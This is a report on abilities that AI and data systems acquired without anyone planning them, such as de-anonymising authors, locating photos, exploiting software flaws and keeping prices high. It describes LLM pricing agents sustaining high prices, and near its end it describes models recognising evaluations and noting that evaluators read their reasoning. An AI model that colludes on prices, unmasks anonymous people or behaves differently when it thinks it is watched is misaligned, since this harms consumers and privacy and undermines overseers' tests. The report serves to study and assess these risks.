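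Even if every detail were true, the anecdote about one household receiving baby coupons from Target would be little evidence that the company's model can predict pregnancy. Suppose Target had mailed the coupons to 10,000 women chosen at random, and 3% of them were pregnant. About 300 pregnant women would have received the coupons, and some of their families would have been surprised. To show that a model can predict pregnancy, somebody has to compare its hits and misses with those of a random mailing like this one.

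The Target story and the meter and network studies show that operational data often contains private facts and that people can build tools to extract them. None of them documents an energy, telecom or retail system in service that began to reveal a private fact unprompted. The better evidence of systems acquiring such an ability without anyone intending it comes from medicine and language models.

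### Medical images

Radiologists generally cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. They scored the networks by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. On datasets not used in training, the AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for chest X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

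The researchers then looked for an ordinary explanation. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Removing bone density information made almost no difference, and neither did restricting training to a single hospital or type of machine. In most cases, one ninth of the image was enough. An earlier study by another group had reached only 0.66, but with 1,296 X-rays and a different training method. Gichoya and colleagues make a strong case that the images contain information about race and that a purpose-built model can extract it, although nobody knows which features carry it.

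They also found that a probe could read race from the internal features of a model built to detect disease, not race. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* likewise found substantial information about age, sex and race in the features of models that detect diseases in chest X-rays, eye images and photographs of skin.

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) accept that such features encode race but deny that this test can show whether a model uses it. To illustrate their argument, suppose a model has two features, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, that vary independently and by the same amount. The disease score is x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>, and the best predictor of race is x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>. A probe can recover race from the two features, yet the disease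 score is uncorrelated with race. The probe cannot distinguish this harmless case from one in which the disease score correlates with race.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured the difference on 230,697 X-rays from about 60,500 patients at one American hospital. They took the features X that a model produced for each image, estimated the part X̂(a) that a linear formula could predict from an attribute a such as race, and subtracted it:

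X̃ = X − X̂(a).

They then trained one classifier on X and another on X̃ to detect ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. If removing the attribute lowered the AUC, detection had depended on it. The results below are averages over six models.

| Attribute | How well the features revealed it (AUC) | Loss in detecting findings after its removal (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
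| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The easiest attribute to read, sex, was almost useless for the task, and heart failure mattered most despite being harder to read. The subtraction removes only what a linear formula can find, so a more flexible network could still read race from what was left, with an AUC of 0.91. But when Kim and colleagues repeated the removal for five attributes with a nonlinear method, the ranking stayed the same. The models were also less accurate for some racial groups than for others, by an average of 0.069. This is far more than the loss from removing race, so the linear use of race does not seem to cause the gaps.

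The study classifies four of the six models as trained on everyday images rather than medical ones. These four models' features still revealed race, which suggests that a hospital should expect the features of almost any capable image model to contain this information.

Work on tissue samples shows how such a result can mislead. Cancer researchers often train models on scanned slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a collection from many hospitals. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* found that models can recognise which hospital a slide came from, even after researchers evened out the stain colours. Suppose two hospitals sent equal numbers of slides, and 80% of patients at one and 20% at the other are Black. A model that recognises only the hospital would get race right 80% of the time without detecting anything about race in the tissue.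 When the researchers kept each hospital's slides entirely in either the training set or the test set, accuracy for demographic, clinical and genetic features consistently fell, though usually by a small amount.

Some systems seem to pick up little private information. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* examined a model that reads pathology reports and determines where in the body a cancer started. Few of the features the model relied on also helped to predict race. Removing the shared features changed its accuracy for the three largest racial groups by at most 1.1 percentage points. This is a weaker test than training a new classifier on all the features, but it suggests that the result for X-rays may not apply to every medical model.

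### Anonymous text

In 2023, Staab and colleagues reported that language models can infer personal attributes from people's posts in online forums. The models used clues a skilled investigator would notice, and mainly made the work cheaper. More recently, some models have become able to identify the author of an anonymous text from the text alone, which is harder for people to do by hand.

Users noticed after release that a model could identify who had written a passage. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument, April 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.7, named her when she gave it 125 words from an unpublished draft and asked who had written them. It named her again on a friend's computer, and also when given a school progress report and a college application essay written 15 years earlier. The previous version had suggested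 somebody else as the author of a film review. The model failed to identify friends of Piper's who had published little, although it sometimes named other members of their circle. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that one of its own journalists got the same result with a passage from his 2019 book, but this is weaker evidence because the book may have been in the model's training data.

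It is unclear when the ability first appeared. In the forum discussion *Claude doesn't know who you are*, one writer says that Claude had been able to recognise them since Opus 4.5, before the test became popular. The same writer tried Opus 4.8 on a text that Opus 4.7 had identified correctly. Opus 4.8 needed four rounds of persuasion before it would guess, and then guessed wrong, but it succeeded with another text. A user who asked it once and was refused might have concluded that it lacked the ability.

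A controlled study followed in December. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the record of who wrote them had ever been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Each model received one review and a short prompt, with no internet access, list of candidates or samples of anybody's writing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of the reviews, Opus 5.5 for 49%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon for 38% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 22%. Picking names at random from the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers would give the right answer less than 0.03% of the time. When the researchers gave Fable 5.2 that list for a sample of 2,000 reviews, it named the right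 person for 76%, although only 84% of the correct names were on the list.

The subject of a text explains part of this. Few people are qualified to review a paper on a narrow topic, and some reviewers recommend their own work. In a separate set of public reviews, Fable 5.2 correctly identified the reviewer 80% of the time when reviewers cited themselves and 17% when they did not. To separate topic from writing, the researchers tested Opus 5.5 on 34 new research papers. When given five keywords and asked who works on the problem, it named one of the paper's authors in 12% of cases. This rose to 53% when it was given the title and abstract, and to 76% when it was given the full text and asked directly who wrote it.

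As far as outsiders can tell, no company trained its models to identify anonymous reviewers. The models are trained mainly to predict text, and knowing how particular people write helps with that. The ability therefore counts as unplanned, and it is the clearest case in any of these fields. The models gave names only when the researchers asked, but Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused on fewer than 2% of the texts.

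The fact also comes from a different place than in the electricity case. Let F be a private fact about a household, D its meter readings and M(D) the output of a forecasting model that has no other information about that household. A theorem of information theory then states that

I(F; M(D)) ≤ I(F; D),

where I measures how much one quantity tells you about another. The forecaster can make a fact easier to read, but cannot add to what the readings contain. A language model can, because its parameters hold traces of what the author published elsewhere. An anonymous staff survey might contain nothing that identifies an employee to a colleague and still be enough for a model that has learned from ten years of the employee's blog posts.

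Identification by writing style mainly threatens people who have published a lot. Desai and colleagues asked each model to rate its familiarity with a person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. On Reddit, it found the username behind 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts in that forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by people with none. Most customers of an electricity company have published little, so a model that reads their complaints would probably not identify them by style. However, raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, which uses more computing time, increased its success from 8% to 38% for accounts with which it was only slightly familiar.

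AI agents can use web search to identify people whom a model could not identify from its training data alone. Lermen and colleagues removed the names and links from the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and gave a description of each user to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 226 users and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. All 338 had once linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay hidden.

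To match larger numbers of people, the researchers built a program that summarises each person's posts, searches for similar profiles and has a language model compare the best candidates. It had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000. At a threshold where 99% of its answers were correct, it found 45% of the matches. An older method that compared lists of attributes such as cities and employers found 0.1%. The program was built for this task, although the language models it uses were not. The agent is a closer example of an unplanned ability, because it needed only a description and an instruction.

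Rewriting a text partly protects its author from being identified. When Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon disguise the style of a set of private reviews, the success rate of the two models tested fell from about 41% to 15%. On Reddit comments, the rate for Opus 5.5 fell only from 17% to 10%, because a comment's content can reveal its author even when its style does not.

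## Which unplanned abilities have appeared in general-purpose models and pricing systems?

Language models have turned out to have several abilities that nobody set out to build, such as identifying who wrote an anonymous review. Other well-documented examples involve arithmetic, photographs and software security. Outside language models, the most closely studied example is pricing software that keeps prices high without any agreement between the sellers.

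### Reasoning step by step

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to continue text, and its 2020 paper on the model found that it failed at most multiplication. Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* reports that in July 2020, early customers and players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure that ran on GPT-3, wrote scenes in which a character works through the sum one step at a time. The model could then solve many problems it had failed before, which nobody had predicted.

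Gwern offers a simple explanation of why writing out the steps helps. If a problem takes n steps and the model gets each one right with probability P, it solves the whole problem with probability P<sup>n</sup>. For five steps, P = 0.9 gives 59% and P = 0.99 gives 95%, so a modest improvement on each step greatly improves the result. A language model of this kind also has no working memory except the text it has already produced, so if it has to answer at once, it has nowhere to put the intermediate results.

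Academic papers came later. In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) described "chain of thought" prompting, in which the prompt contains worked examples for the model to imitate. A few months afterwards, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the examples were unnecessary. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the answer, without changing the model.

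They also tried two ways of asking for the final answer, one adapted to the question's format and one that always began "The answer is". The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each.

| Test | Direct answer (adapted / fixed wording) | Step by step (adapted / fixed wording) |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 17.7 / 22.7 | 78.7 / 79.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10.4 / 12.5 | 40.7 / 40.5 |
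| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 12.7 / 54.3 | 54.8 / 52.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 / 72.6 | 64.6 / 64.0 |

The gains in arithmetic are large with either wording. On StrategyQA, reasoning appears to quadruple the score with the adapted wording, but there is no gain with the fixed wording. The adapted wording's 12.7% baseline was badly elicited, since guessing would get about half of such questions right. On common-sense questions, the extra sentence made the model slightly worse.

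Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and the paper by Wei and colleagues. On this view, for a year and a half a public model had been far more capable than people thought, and it may be impossible to evaluate models reliably before release. By Gwern's dates, the players needed only weeks to find the method. An assessor who relied on academic papers would have learned of it about 18 months after they did.

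### Locating photographs

OpenAI gave GPT-4 the ability to analyse images as a general tool for answering questions about pictures. Its testers noticed that the model could also often tell where a photograph was taken. In the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (25 September 2023), OpenAI described this as a risk to people who do not want others to know where they are. It added that the model could usually identify nothing more precise than the city, which made it less likely that anyone could find a person's exact location with the model alone.

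The public noticed almost 19 months later, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. These models can crop, rotate and enlarge an image while they reason about it. Mezha's *ChatGPT's new image processing feature sparks viral "reverse location search" trend* reports that users combined these tools with web search and found o3 particularly good at recognising cities, landmarks and individual restaurants. The trend was already under way on 17 April, when BGR published *ChatGPT can now guess where a photo was taken* (2025).

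It is less clear that the ability was new in o3. Manual do Usuário's *ChatGPT can guess the location of photos* traces the craze to an example in OpenAI's announcement, and cites a finding by the news site TechCrunch that o3 was not much better at the task than the older GPT-4o. If that comparison is right, much of the ability had been available for some time, and the announcement mainly prompted people to try it.

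The first tests were informal. *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (Willison, 2025) describes five rounds between o3 and Sam Patterson, an expert at GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a picture was taken. Patterson made the better guess in three rounds, but o3 won narrowly on points because its two best guesses were much closer. When Patterson planted false coordinates in the image files, o3 detected that they did not match the scenery. Five rounds are too few to rank a model against a person, but they show that o3 used the image itself and not just the data stored with it.

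Researchers then tested models on pictures that people might want to keep private. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study of 50 personal selfies, in which o3 was far more accurate than people without special training. *Not Where You Think* (2026) used 525 ordinary photographs from around the world and found that they still revealed locations after metadata and obvious identifiers were removed. General features of a scene mostly narrowed down the region, while a precise answer depended on small local details. Someone who crops out a street sign may therefore hide their address but still reveal which city they are in.

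In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), models combined clues from three photographs in the same social media post. GPT-5 came within 1 km of the right place in 33% of cases and within 25 km in 78%, while Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 25% and 88%. These percentages match samples of nine posts for GPT-5 and eight for Claude, so the sample was probably tiny, and the instructions were designed to maximize the models' performance. Even so, the results make it unlikely that models in general can locate photographs only to the nearest city, and *GeoCloak* (2026) describes accuracy as approaching street level. The reassuring 2023 result came from testing one model and became outdated as models improved.

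### Finding flaws in software

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit security flaws in software. Anthropic gave access to a limited group of companies and organisations so that they could repair important software first.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to exploit software flaws, and that the skill followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The improvements that help a model repair a flaw also help it exploit one. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account against the training data, but it is plausible, because a programmer who fixes a flaw usually has to find it first and understand what it lets people do.

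The jump was abrupt by the company's own measurements. A month earlier, it had written that its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In one test, the models had to turn known faults in part of the Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in 250. The test left out the browser's other layers of protection, and nearly all the successes used the same two faults, which Mozilla has since repaired. Without those two, Mythos Preview generally made only partial progress, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*.

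The standard tests had become too easy to show the size of the change. Anthropic states in the system card that the model solved every challenge it was given from one public set, in all ten tries at each, and had outgrown nearly all the company's existing tests of this kind. Anthropic therefore tested it on real software, where an unknown flaw cannot have been in the training data.

Within weeks, an outside evaluation, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, reported a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. With a budget of 100 million tokens, the model completed an average of 22 steps of the 32-step simulated network attack, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty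 for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

In May, AISI tested a newer version, which finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts and also solved a second one that the earlier version had failed to solve. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that the model seemed to have gained new capabilities in a month. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains instead that some testers had received an early internal version, while the selected organisations had been using a stronger one since 7 April. The published results had therefore understated the abilities those organisations already had. A certificate based on the early version would have done the same, even though it named the correct model.

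Epoch AI also estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend set by earlier models, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The estimate combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of them about exploiting flaws. The evidence that the model was ahead at finding flaws is weaker. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations rose steeply after the launch, but so did spending on the search, to which Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits. In curl, a heavily checked data transfer program whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Earlier models may have been nearly as good at finding flaws, with fewer people paying to use them for it.

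### Prices that stay high

Many shops and petrol stations use software to set prices. Its designers want it to earn more for the seller, and sellers normally compete for customers. Economists worried that such programs might instead learn to keep prices high together. In 2016 the lawyers Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke discussed this possibility at length in *Virtual Competition*, before there was much evidence either way.

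Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) tested it in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They simulated a market with two sellers, each run by a simple learning method called Q-learning. The program keeps a table with an entry Q(s, p) for every situation s and every price p it could charge. Here the situation is the pair of prices from the previous period. After each sale it updates one entry:

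Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [profit + δ max Q(s′, p′)],

where s′ is the new situation, p′ ranges over the prices available next time, α sets how fast old estimates give way to new ones, and δ (0.95 in the main experiment) is the weight on future profit. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry and sometimes tries another at random, less often as time goes on. It has no way of sending messages, and nothing in its instructions mentions the rival's interests.

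In this market each unit costs 1 to make. Ordinary competition leads to a price of about 1.47, and two sellers who acted as one company would charge about 1.92. The researchers expressed the result as a share of the possible gain,

Δ = (π − π<sub>N</sub>) / (π<sub>M</sub> − π<sub>N</sub>),

where π is a seller's average profit, π<sub>N</sub> its profit under competition and π<sub>M</sub> its profit if the two acted as one. In the main experiment Δ was about 85%. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, which is still well above competition.

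High prices alone might only mean that the programs had failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price after learning had finished. The other program cut its price too, and over the next few periods both raised their prices back to the earlier level. In most cases, the first program lost more from the cut than it gained. Human cartels deter cheating with the same kind of punishment, and its appearance here is the strongest evidence that the programs had learned a strategy that sustains high prices.

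The result depends on the design of the programs. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) changed the learning method so that a program also calculated what it would have earned at prices it had not charged, and prices fell much closer to the competitive level. An engineer's technical choice could therefore determine whether prices are high or low, even if that choice has no obvious connection to competition law. Learning typically took hundreds of thousands of periods. At one price change a day, 500,000 periods would take almost 1,400 years, so a real seller would have to train the program in a simulation first.

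Evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to a public database. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, first issued in 2020, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied what happened to margins, the difference between the pump price and the wholesale cost. There was no list of the stations that had bought the software, so they looked for stations whose behaviour changed suddenly, for example by changing prices more often or responding faster to rivals.

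A station may also adopt software because its margins are already changing, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The researchers therefore used adoption across each station's brand to predict adoption at the station itself, since a decision at headquarters is less likely to reflect local conditions. In the 2020 version, margins rose by about 9% on average at adopting stations with nearby competitors, and did not rise at stations without any. Where exactly two stations competed, margins stayed the same if one adopted and rose by 28% if both did, which would be a little over 2 cents on a margin of 8 cents a litre.

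This pattern is evidence against the simplest innocent explanation, that the software only predicted demand better, because stations without competitors should then have gained as well. The rise also began only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, as one might expect if the programs needed time to learn. But the researchers could not see the software, and they inferred adoption from the same price data in which they measured the effect. Brown and MacKay have also shown in a theoretical model that software can raise prices simply by reacting faster than its rivals, without any strategy of punishment. The study provides good evidence that the software weakened competition, but weaker evidence that it learned to do so.

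Language models don't need such a long learning period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put agents based on GPT-4 into a market like the one used by Calvano and colleagues. Each agent saw past prices and profits, kept notes for itself and had instructions to maximise long-run profit. Within a few hundred periods, the agents reached prices above the competitive level. Their notes included concerns about price wars. When the researchers changed a few harmless-looking phrases in the instructions, prices changed substantially. A seller could cause such high prices by asking an ordinary chatbot to manage its pricing.

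This ability is legally important because competition law in the European Union and the United States forbids sellers to agree to keep prices up, but generally allows a seller to watch its rivals and adapt to them independently. Two station managers who settle on a price by telephone break the law. If their programs arrive at the same price without any contact, motorists pay just as much, but it is doubtful whether anyone has broken the law. No other unplanned ability has been studied through theory, controlled experiments and data from deployed systems while also raising a legal question that depends on whether anyone intended the result.

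The German result also shows a limit of testing one product at a time. An assessor who tested the software at a single station, against a competitor that didn't use such software, would have found no effect on margins. The effect appeared only when both stations used such software, and neither buyer controls whether the other does.

### Latent, acquired or only untested

The cases differ in when the ability arrived and in who had seen it coming.

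| Ability | Latent or acquired? | Had anyone foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Latent: users of an unchanged model found it | Apparently not |
| Locating photographs | Partly latent; greater precision came with later versions | Yes, OpenAI described it in 2023 |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Came with a new version, and the developer found it before release | The kind of ability, yes; the size of the jump, apparently not |
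| Sustaining high prices | Acquired by programs that learn in use; latent in language models | Yes, by lawyers and economists |

A sceptic could say that only the step-by-step case was a real surprise. OpenAI wrote about the photograph ability before the public noticed it, and an example in its own launch material seems to have set off the craze. AISI had been measuring hacking skill since 2023, and developers had measured it too. A company that trains a model to excel at code should expect it to be good at finding faults in code. The pricing programs had instructions to maximise long-run profit and could store their rivals' past prices, and economists had long argued that sellers in that position can do well by keeping prices high. On this reading, "unplanned" often means that nobody was responsible for testing for the ability, or that the test was too easy.

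The objection is largely right about foresight, but it assumes that everyone who uses the model knows what the developer knows. Anthropic knew about Mythos Preview's security skills before it let others use the model. A software company might build a model with similar skills into a customer-service tool, and the assessor might test the tool only on complaints and refunds. The security skills would then be unplanned for that tool, even if the model's developer had published a long description of what the model can do.

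## Could an assessor have foreseen or detected the ability?

OpenAI knew in 2023 that its model could locate photographs, but apparently nobody expected GPT-3 to solve sums by writing out the steps. An assessor can try to predict a system's abilities, test for them before sale, or watch for them once customers use the system. How well prediction works depends largely on whether abilities appear gradually, which researchers have argued about since 2022.

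### Whether abilities arrive abruptly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 trained with less than about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> computing operations scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply above that amount. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar jump at about 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted either jump.

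The paper also reports that GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance on the same test without the redesign they had suggested, after about eight times as much training. An assessor who had accepted the developers' explanation in 2020 would have expected larger models of the same design to fail too.

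Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring creates the jump. If a test gives credit only when all 20 steps of a task are right, a model that gets each step right with probability p succeeds with probability p<sup>20</sup>. Gwern's explanation of step-by-step reasoning uses the same arithmetic.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task | Expected successes in a test of 50 tasks |
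|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 0.6 |
| 0.85 | 3.9% | 1.9 |
| 0.90 | 12.2% | 6.1 |
| 0.95 | 35.8% | 17.9 |

Success on each step rises smoothly, but success on the whole task goes from about 1% to 36%, and two thirds of that rise comes in the last row. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. With a true success rate of 1.2%, the first model has a 56% chance of failing all 50 tasks in a 50-task test, so it would probably look completely incapable.

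Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many symbols in each answer were wrong, and the improvement with scale became smooth. With a larger set of problems, even all-or-nothing scoring showed that the small models did slightly better than chance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about the probability a model gives to each correct token, which improves smoothly and predictably with scale.

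Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual gains, and on six tasks they found that a finer measure of error improved while the usual scores stayed near chance. But they doubted that scoring fully explained the jumps in score, because these also occur on tests where the model only chooses between given answers.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) raises another objection, that partial credit can reward useless answers. If a model says that 4237 + 5487 = 2724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. The paper also cites tasks, such as translation from French to English, on which scores jumped even with partial credit.

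Newer experiments in the same survey suggest that both sides were partly right. Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small networks at each size, using different random starting points. Near the size at which the ability appeared, the networks fell into two groups, those that had learned the task and those that had not, and the share that had learned it rose smoothly with size. A similar experiment with 80 training runs on small language models also produced separate groups, even when the scoring gave partial credit. A developer usually trains a large model only once, so a forecast that 60% of such runs will succeed could be correct and still leave the assessor unsure whether the model in question will have the ability.

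Sun and Wang (2025) found no sharp jump in published scores for 1,186 models on six tests, or for 4,569 models on six harder ones. This is compatible with Zhao's result, because an average over thousands of models can rise gradually while individual models jump. Gu and colleagues (2025) found a threshold in the training data. When fact-rich text made up less than a critical share of the data, models memorised almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. The jump in memorisation above that share also appeared in a continuous measure of error, so the choice of scoring method cannot explain it.

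All-or-nothing scoring therefore probably explains many of the jumps reported in 2022, but not all of them.

### What a forecast can offer

Even if progress is smooth, a forecast for a long task can be badly wrong. Suppose an assessor estimates from smaller models' results that the next model will get each step of a 20-step task right with probability 0.95, give or take 0.02. Its success rate on the whole task could then be anywhere from 23% (0.93<sup>20</sup>) to 54% (0.97<sup>20</sup>).

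Berti and colleagues list several forecasting methods. One, PASSUNTIL, has a model attempt a task repeatedly until it succeeds. This can measure success rates far below 1%, and so reveal progress long before an ordinary test would. It works best when a computer can check the answers, as in programming. Another, FLP, predicts a model's error on ordinary text from the planned amount of computing, then uses that error to predict its scores on particular tasks.

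Some evidence links a model's error on training text to its test scores. Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes and found that, on several tests, scores stayed near chance until the error fell below a certain value, which was similar for all three sizes. But researchers can find this value only after some model has passed it, and the link may not hold when the data change. Elhady and colleagues (2025) describe two models with the same error on text and very different abilities.

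These methods all need a named task, and most need a series of smaller models trained in the same way. The developer may have such a series, but an outside assessor usually does not and can only compare the model with earlier releases. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to be roughly in line with the existing trend, based partly on information from the company. Such a trend predicts the usual pace of progress but not exceptions such as Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI put about seven months ahead of trend.

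Developers are also unsure how far ahead they can predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI even for the next few months.

This dispute has little bearing on the electricity forecaster, which is a narrow model and not the latest in a series of ever larger ones. Its assessor could have taken the simpler approach of asking which private facts change a household's consumption. Given the published research on meter readings, the assessor could reasonably have planned to check for absence and, more speculatively, illness. They would still have needed to test whether the forecasts revealed either.

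### What a clean test result proves

Suppose the supplier's chatbot is not supposed to reveal which homes are empty. An assessor tries n independent prompts, and none of them gets the chatbot to do so. Let q be the true probability that a prompt of this kind succeeds. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest q that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this probability to 5%:

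(1 − q)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n.

Under the "rule of three", if something never happens in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials the bound is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%.

A bound of 0.1% allows for up to 1,000 disclosures a year if staff send the chatbot a million prompts in that time. If the true rate is one in 100,000, the assessor had a 3% chance of seeing a disclosure in 3,000 trials, and the supplier should expect about ten in the first year. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million trials without a disclosure.

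The trials also have to resemble the prompts that staff will send. Suppose 1% of real prompts include a spreadsheet with a whole street's readings, and none of the assessor's did. Those prompts might succeed every time, and the trials give no information about them, so the bound on the overall rate rises to about 1.1%, eleven times as high as before.

Repetition can make a test look larger than it is. If the assessor ran ten prompts 300 times each, there were 3,000 trials but only ten different prompts. If each prompt either always works or never does, the bound is 26%.

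The bound also applies only to the way the assessor ran the system. For example, 300 failures at AISI's simulated network attack with a budget of 10 million tokens would put the success rate at that budget below about 1%, but would not rule out the successes that Mythos Preview had with ten times as many tokens.

Sometimes the tests are too easy to show the limits of a model's abilities. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR concluded that these tasks could not provide an upper bound and that it would need to develop more hard ones. In the meantime, it had to rely on other evidence to judge that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

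Even after a long investigation, it may be unclear whether a model had a named ability on a given date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the company's report and extensive other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Few assessors of ordinary products will have this much evidence or a predefined ability to look for.

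### Searching for an ability nobody has named

An assessor can test for an ability only after somebody has thought of it, because the test needs a task, some cases with known answers and a scoring rule. The electricity assessor could have checked a million forecasts without learning that they reveal which homes are empty, because the only score was the error in kilowatt-hours. The rule of three does not help here, because it requires the assessor to recognise an occurrence.

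In an open-ended search, testers explore what the system does instead of working from a list of abilities. For a chatbot, they can spend a week trying whatever occurs to them. For the forecaster, an analyst can group households by the model's outputs and then look for what each group has in common. The supplier's analyst found the pattern this way, without setting out to find it.

An assessor can also fit a probe to the model's activations for each of a long list of private facts, including many unrelated to the system's purpose. The main difficulty is usually getting the labels. To test whether the activations reveal illness, somebody has to know who was ill in a few thousand households, and the supplier may have no lawful or decent way to ask.

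A long list also produces false alarms. Suppose an assessor checks an electricity model for 100 facts it does not encode, such as whether a customer is left-handed. If the assessor accepts any result that would occur by chance at most 5% of the time, about five of the facts will appear to be encoded. Repeating those five checks on new households should remove nearly all the false alarms.

Open-ended searches and probes can reveal an unexpected ability in a system but cannot rule out others. There is no complete list of possible abilities, so an assessor cannot calculate what share the search has covered. It seems fair to blame an assessor for missing a fact that published studies had already extracted from the same kind of data, but not for missing something nobody had thought of.

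### Models that recognise a test

A further problem with testing language models is that some can tell a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate test prompts from ordinary prompts in all six models studied, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer (guessing would give 0.5). The models therefore carry some information about the difference, but the probes may detect little more than the tidier format of test questions.

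*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) uses eight experiments on 37 open models to try to separate real recognition of a test from effects of format. Its main conclusion is that safety claims based on standard tests can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of recognition they measured.

In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's work. The same report says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

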